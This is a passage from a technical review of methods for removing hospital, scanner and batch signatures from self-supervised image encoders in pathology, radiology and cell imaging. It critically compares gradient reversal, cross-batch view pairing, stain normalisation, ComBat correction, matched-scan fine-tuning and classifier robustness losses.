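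Slides remained easy to identify after the tiles were converted to grey, so their signature includes texture or other traces besides colour. Hospital signatures also appear to include more than colour. When Kömen and colleagues adjusted all tiles to a common stain, linear probes for most encoders still identified the hospital with over 97 per cent accuracy on the lymph-node tiles and over 80 per cent on the lung tiles.

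## Experiments that remove site information

If entangled site information causes models to fail at new hospitals, removing it should improve their results there. Several groups have tried this, and their experiments test for cause better than audits do. But few methods remove site information without changing anything else, so a gain or loss may have another explanation.

### Gradient reversal on chest X-rays

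Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026), in *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer*, measured both transfer and site information in the same encoders. They started with a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, initialized with ImageNet weights, and pretrained it with a SimCLR-style loss on unlabelled X-rays from the NIH and Stanford's CheXpert. They then froze the encoder, trained a linear pneumonia classifier on NIH labels, and tested it on images from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) pneumonia challenge.

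A second version added gradient reversal, which trains an encoder to defeat a site classifier attached to its features. The site classifier learns in the usual way, by changing its weights $\phi$ to lower its loss. When the gradient of that loss passes back into the encoder, its sign flips, so the encoder's weights $\theta$ change to raise the site loss while lowering the contrastive one:

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \eta\, w\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{site}}}{\partial \phi}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{con}}}{\partial \theta} - w\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{site}}}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

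Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $w$, which was 0.2, sets the strength of the reversal. The table gives means and standard deviations over three training runs. The site probe classified images as NIH or CheXpert, so chance is 50 per cent.

| Encoder | AUROC on RSNA | Site probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet weights only | 0.674 ± 0.015 | Nearly perfect |
| Contrastive pretraining | 0.780 ± 0.020 | 98.9% |
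| Contrastive pretraining with gradient reversal | 0.724 ± 0.096 | 85.0% |

Contrastive pretraining improved transfer considerably, although the site could still be identified almost perfectly from the encoder's output. An encoder can evidently work better on another collection without losing site information. The encoder probably kept this information because the only augmentations were crops and small rotations, which leave brightness and contrast the same in both views.

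Gradient reversal removed some site information, but the mean AUROC fell by 0.056. The three runs varied so much that the standard error of that difference is also about 0.056, so the experiment cannot show whether the reversal hurt performance or had no effect. Part of the variation may arise because Bouaziz and Chebouba chose the final classifier by its AUROC on an NIH validation set with only 27 pneumonia cases.

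The result is also only weak evidence that site information is not a cause of failure. The probe's accuracy was 85 per cent, so much of the site information remained. The encoder also learned to suppress differences between NIH and CheXpert, but the classifier was transferred from NIH to RSNA, which may differ in other ways.

The RSNA images may not come from a new hospital. Bouaziz and Chebouba describe them as compiled from multiple institutions, but the challenge appears to have taken them from the NIH's public collection and added new labels from radiologists. The paper does not mention checking whether the training and test sets share images. If they do, the encoder may have trained on some of the test images, and the gain from 0.674 to 0.780 would be weak evidence of transfer between hospitals. The CheXpert test images do come from another hospital, and gradient reversal scored 0.800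 on them, but only eight of the 202 showed pneumonia.

Zhang and Li's invariance method also trains an encoder against a hospital classifier. It did better than its baselines on patient records, but it was again tested at only one held-out hospital.

### Pairing images across batches

Changing the views used in training can make an encoder less likely to represent site. Haslum, Matsoukas and colleagues (2022), in *Metadata-guided Consistency Learning for High Content Images*, tried this on 59,050 images from RxRx1, a public set of cell images. The images came from 24 batches, each with the same 1,139 genetic treatments. The task was to identify the treatment, and they used 16 batches for training, four for tuning and four for testing.

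Features from ordinary DINO and BYOL clustered by batch. Haslum and colleagues then took the two views from separate images of the same treatment, each from a different batch. In the terms of von Kügelgen and colleagues, this changes the batch signature from content, which both views share, to style, which varies between them, while the effect of the treatment remains shared. An encoder that represents the batch now gives the two views different outputs, which raises the loss. The method doesn't require anyone to identify the signature or design an augmentation that imitates it.

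The table gives nearest-neighbour accuracy in per cent, before and after a simple correction that rescales each batch using its untreated control wells. The last column shows a version of kBET in which high values mean well-mixed batches.

| Training | Accuracy, raw | Accuracy, corrected | Batch mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 14.3 | 25.0 | 6.9 |
| DINO, paired across batches | 41.5 | 55.3 | 12.5 |
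| BYOL | 9.4 | 15.1 | 17.0 |
| BYOL, paired across batches | 42.1 | 47.4 | 35.7 |
| CDCL | 53.6 | 63.1 | 22.3 |
| Supervised on treatments | 51.4 | 53.5 | 24.1 |

The full method, cross-domain consistency learning (CDCL), extends the paired version of DINO with the Barlow Twins loss, which discourages redundant outputs, and a separate centre for each batch. Suppose DINO's teacher gives every image from batch A the scores (2, 0) on two categories and every image from batch B the scores (0, 2). The usual shared centre is (1, 1), and subtracting it leaves (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the scores still separate the batches. Subtracting each batch's own centre gives (0, 0) for both. Haslum and colleagues introduced the two additions together, so the results do not show how much each contributed.

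Pairing across batches roughly tripled DINO's raw accuracy and more than quadrupled BYOL's, but it also gave the encoder information about which images had received the same treatment. The supervised model, which had the treatment labels but no special pairing, reached 51.4 per cent, so the labels could account for much of the gain. Pairing images of the same treatment within one batch would have been a useful control. The mixing scores are also inconclusive, because paired DINO was far more accurate than ordinary BYOL but mixed batches no better, and the scores varied widely between test batches.

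The benefit was smaller when labels for the final task were available. On a second dataset, where the task was to identify how a compound acts, frozen CDCL features gave 14.3 per cent accuracy and frozen ImageNet features 8.3 per cent. After fine-tuning, the accuracies were 22.6 and 21.8 per cent, a negligible difference given standard deviations of more than 4 points.

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Cell Painting Image Representation Cross-Well Aligned Masked Learning via Siamese Network*, applied a similar idea to two objectives. Their method, CWA-MSN, trains a Masked Siamese Network, the self-distillation method that Assran and colleagues analysed, on pairs of views from different wells with the same treatment. The wells may be on different plates or in different batches. They also tested CropMAE, a masked autoencoder that uses one image to help reconstruct the hidden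 patches of another.

The encoders were trained on about 200,000 images and tested on a separate dataset of cells with silenced genes. The table gives the proportion of known gene relationships in the CORUM database that each encoder recovered. For random features, the proportion was 0.107.

| Source of the two views | Masked Siamese Network | Masked autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| One well | 0.281 | 0.338 |
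| Two wells with the same treatment | 0.386 | 0.348 |

The masked autoencoder did better than the Siamese network when the views came from one well and worse when they came from two, so which objective does better can depend on the source of the views. Pairing probably helped the autoencoder less because its loss still compares pixels, whereas the Siamese network only has to produce matching representations. To reconstruct the second well accurately, the autoencoder has to reproduce that well's brightness and staining, so keeping batch information helps lower its loss.

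As in the RxRx1 experiment, the pairs gave the encoder treatment labels as well as variation between batches. Still, the Siamese network trained on single wells scored lower than an encoder trained only on photographs, which scored 0.342. Ordinary self-distillation on cell images can therefore be worse than no training on cells.

### Stain normalisation and batch correction

A hospital that downloads a finished encoder can adjust the slides before they enter it or the features that come out, but it cannot change how the developers made the views. Stain normalisation adjusts the colours of each image to match a reference. Batch correction shifts and rescales the features so that those from different sites have similar distributions. Kömen and colleagues tested both in the PathoROB study and found that they reduced but did not eliminate the risk of diagnostic errors caused by the hospital signature.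 BIFOLD calls the reduction substantial.

The effect of stain normalisation depends on the method. Reinhard's method matches the average and spread of each colour channel to a reference, while Macenko's estimates the colours of the two dyes on each slide and adjusts them separately. *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) compared the two on lymph-node images, with site and tissue class completely correlated in the training data. With Reinhard's method, several pathology encoders had an AUROC near zero, meaning that their classifiers ranked nearly every normal image above nearly every tumour image. AUROCs were higher with Macenko's method. Neither method is designed to remove differences in sharpness or texture, which may be why Kömen and colleagues could still identify hospitals after adjusting the stain.

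Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested ComBat, a batch correction method that estimates and removes each centre's effect on the mean and spread of every feature. They tested all 48 combinations of six pathology encoders, four datasets and two kinds of slide classifier. For each, they increased the correlation between centre and diagnosis in the training data from a Cramér's V of 0 to 1, always tested on uncorrelated data, and averaged the accuracy over the whole range.

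ComBat lowered this average in 34 combinations and raised it in 14, with a mean change of −0.63 points. It improved results in nine of 12 combinations on the CAMELYON16 lymph-node slides, once by 7.8 points, but worsened them in 11 of 12 on breast-cancer slides from TCGA, once by 8.5 points.

### When site and disease are correlated

Batch correction can remove useful information if patients differ between hospitals, because a difference in average features may reflect disease as well as equipment. Suppose an encoder has a feature that is 1 for every tumour slide and 0 for every normal one. In the opening example, this feature averages 0.8 at hospital A and 0.2 at hospital B. The table shows the effect of subtracting each hospital's average, both in that example and in a case where A sends only tumours and B only normal tissue.

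| Slide | Original feature | Corrected, 80% and 20% tumour | Corrected, 100% and 0% tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour from A | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Normal from A | 0 | −0.8 | No such slides |
| Tumour from B | 1 | 0.8 | No such slides |
| Normal from B | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |

Most of the slides are tumours from A or normal tissue from B, and the correction shrinks the gap between these two groups from 1 to 0.4. With a noisier feature, the groups would start to overlap. When hospital and diagnosis are completely correlated, the correction removes the gap entirely. ComBat can preserve the effect of a known diagnosis, but a hospital does not know the diagnosis of a new slide. This problem could explain some of the losses that Carretero and colleagues found, although they do not report ComBat's effect separately at each level of correlation.

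A fall in accuracy after correction is therefore ambiguous. *Deep feature batch correction using ComBat for machine learning* (2024) found that ComBat made patients' race and response to treatment harder to predict from tissue slides, but did not affect prediction of microsatellite instability, a genetic feature (AUROC 0.667 before and 0.669 after). According to the paper, ComBat removed confounding and preserved true biological signals. That may be right, but ComBat could also have made treatment response harder to predict partly by removing real biology that differed between sites.

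Gradient reversal has the same weakness as Zhang and Li's objective. When tumours are more common at some hospitals than others, an encoder can reduce the site classifier to chance only by discarding tumour status too. Bouaziz and Chebouba suggest that such a conflict might have limited their method. But pneumonia was rare in both of their pretraining collections, at 0.9 per cent of images in NIH and 2.4 per cent in CheXpert. With equal numbers of images from each, pneumonia status would identify the collection with only about 51 per cent accuracy, so the correlation between pneumonia and collection is unlikely to explain their result.

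### Training on the same tissue from several scanners

One way to avoid the conflict is to scan the same slide on several scanners. Every image then shows the same tissue and has the same diagnosis, so an encoder can discard everything that differs between the images without losing any information about disease. This holds however strongly site and diagnosis are correlated in other data.

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) introduced SPECTRA, which applies this idea to pretrained pathology encoders. It trains on PLISM, a public dataset of 46 tissue types with 13 stains and seven scanners. Software has aligned the images, so each of 16,278 locations appears in all 91 combinations of stain and scanner. SPECTRA uses an InfoNCE loss to train small modules added to the encoder, which amount to less than 5 per cent of the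 encoder's parameters. Each positive pair shows the same location under two combinations. All 899 negatives come from the same combination as the correct match, following the recommendation to take negatives from a single site.

*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* reports similar gains from another method, whose details are unpublished. The table gives the PathoROB robustness index for the five encoders that both studies tested.

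| Encoder | Before | After the unpublished method | After SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The weakest encoders gained the most, and four of the five ended with nearly the same score. SPECTRA's gains are slightly overstated because its developers used the same index to measure them and to decide when to stop training.

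Accuracy on other tasks mostly improved too, though by much less. The unpublished method raised the average score on 63 slide-level tasks from 54.9 to 56.6 per cent, and all ten encoders in that study gained. The average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411. The exceptions were GenBio-PathFM, whose gene-activity correlation fell by 0.002, and H0-mini, which ranked slightly lower on a benchmark of tile-level tasks.

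SPECTRA raised the average AUROC on 38 slide-level tasks by 0.009 to 0.038, depending on the encoder, but its drawbacks were clearer. Four of the seven encoders became less well calibrated, and on one set of tissue tiles from TCGA, performance fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. Each of TCGA's site codes belongs to a single type of cancer, so recognising the site reveals the cancer type. The encoders may have lost this shortcut, which had inflated their scores, or they may have lost real biological information, and the experiment cannot show which. Images of different stains in PLISM come from neighbouring slices of tissue, not from the same slice, so the training could also have taught the encoders to ignore small biological differences.

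Matched scans are expensive, and strong augmentation may be a cheaper substitute. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) used strong augmentation to train a small adapter for existing encoders. They found fewer signs of dataset-specific information in the features, but concluded only that the features may be more robust.

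### Changing the classifier instead of the encoder

Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models for computational pathology*, left the encoders unchanged and trained the slide classifier to be less sensitive to differences between scanners. They used eight pathology encoders and 27,042 slide images from 6,155 patients with colorectal cancer. Many slides had been scanned on two or more scanners. They added two robustness losses to the usual classification loss. The first is a contrastive loss that makes the classifier's internal features similar for the same piece of tissue on different scanners. The second is the squared difference between the classifier's final scores for the two images of a slide.

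One experiment tested survival prediction on about 2,900 patients from a British trial. Each patient had one slide stained and scanned in the UK and another stained in Norway and scanned on five scanners. Without the robustness losses, two images from the same patient led to the same predicted outcome in 75 to 91 per cent of cases, depending on the encoder. Adding the losses raised agreement above 93 per cent for six of the eight encoders. The ranking of patients by survival also improved significantly for every encoder except Virchow2.

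Accuracy improved more in a second task, predicting whether an early tumour had spread to the lymph nodes. The test patients came from 21 Dutch hospitals. With Virchow2's features, AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.73 and agreement between scanners rose from 80 to 97 per cent. Accuracy improved significantly for all eight encoders.

These gains depend on the weight of the robustness losses. A classifier could be perfectly consistent by giving every patient the same score, but it would then be useless for diagnosis, and very high weights did reduce accuracy. The best weight ranged from 7.5 to 150 across encoders and tasks, so a hospital would need separate data to choose it.

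This result is the strongest evidence that site information causes errors through the way a classifier uses it. A linear probe could still identify the scanner from the encoders' features with at least 98.6 per cent accuracy, yet the new classifiers depended on the scanner much less and were usually more accurate. The result also suggests that much of the entanglement is reversible, as in the representation $(t + 0.5s,\; s)$, where a classifier can learn to subtract the stain if doing so lowers its loss on the training data. Most of the improvement in consistency came from the loss on the final scores. Making internal features similar without that loss had a smaller and less reliable effect, probably because later layers can amplify any remaining differences.

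### Which remedies suit which objective

Remedies that act before or after pretraining do not depend on how the encoder learned. The others have to fit the pretraining loss.

| Remedy | Masked reconstruction | Contrastive learning | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stain normalisation or batch correction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on matched scans | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robustness losses on the classifier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
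| Gradient reversal | Yes, but it conflicts with the pixel loss | Yes | Yes |
| Pairing views across sites | Only with a modified decoder task | Yes | Yes |
| Negatives from one site | No | Yes | No |
| A separate centre for each site | No | No | Yes, in DINO |

Gradient reversal conflicts with masked reconstruction because the decoder needs information about how dark a slide is to fill in its missing patches. A possible solution is to give the decoder the site label directly, as scVI does with the batch labels of cells. For contrastive learning and self-distillation, pairing images across sites is simple in a laboratory that repeats the same treatment in every batch. Hospitals don't have such repeats, so they would have to rescan slides or pair different patients with the same diagnosis. Rescanning addresses only differences between scanners, and pairing by diagnosis requires labels and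 may teach the encoder to ignore real differences between those patients.
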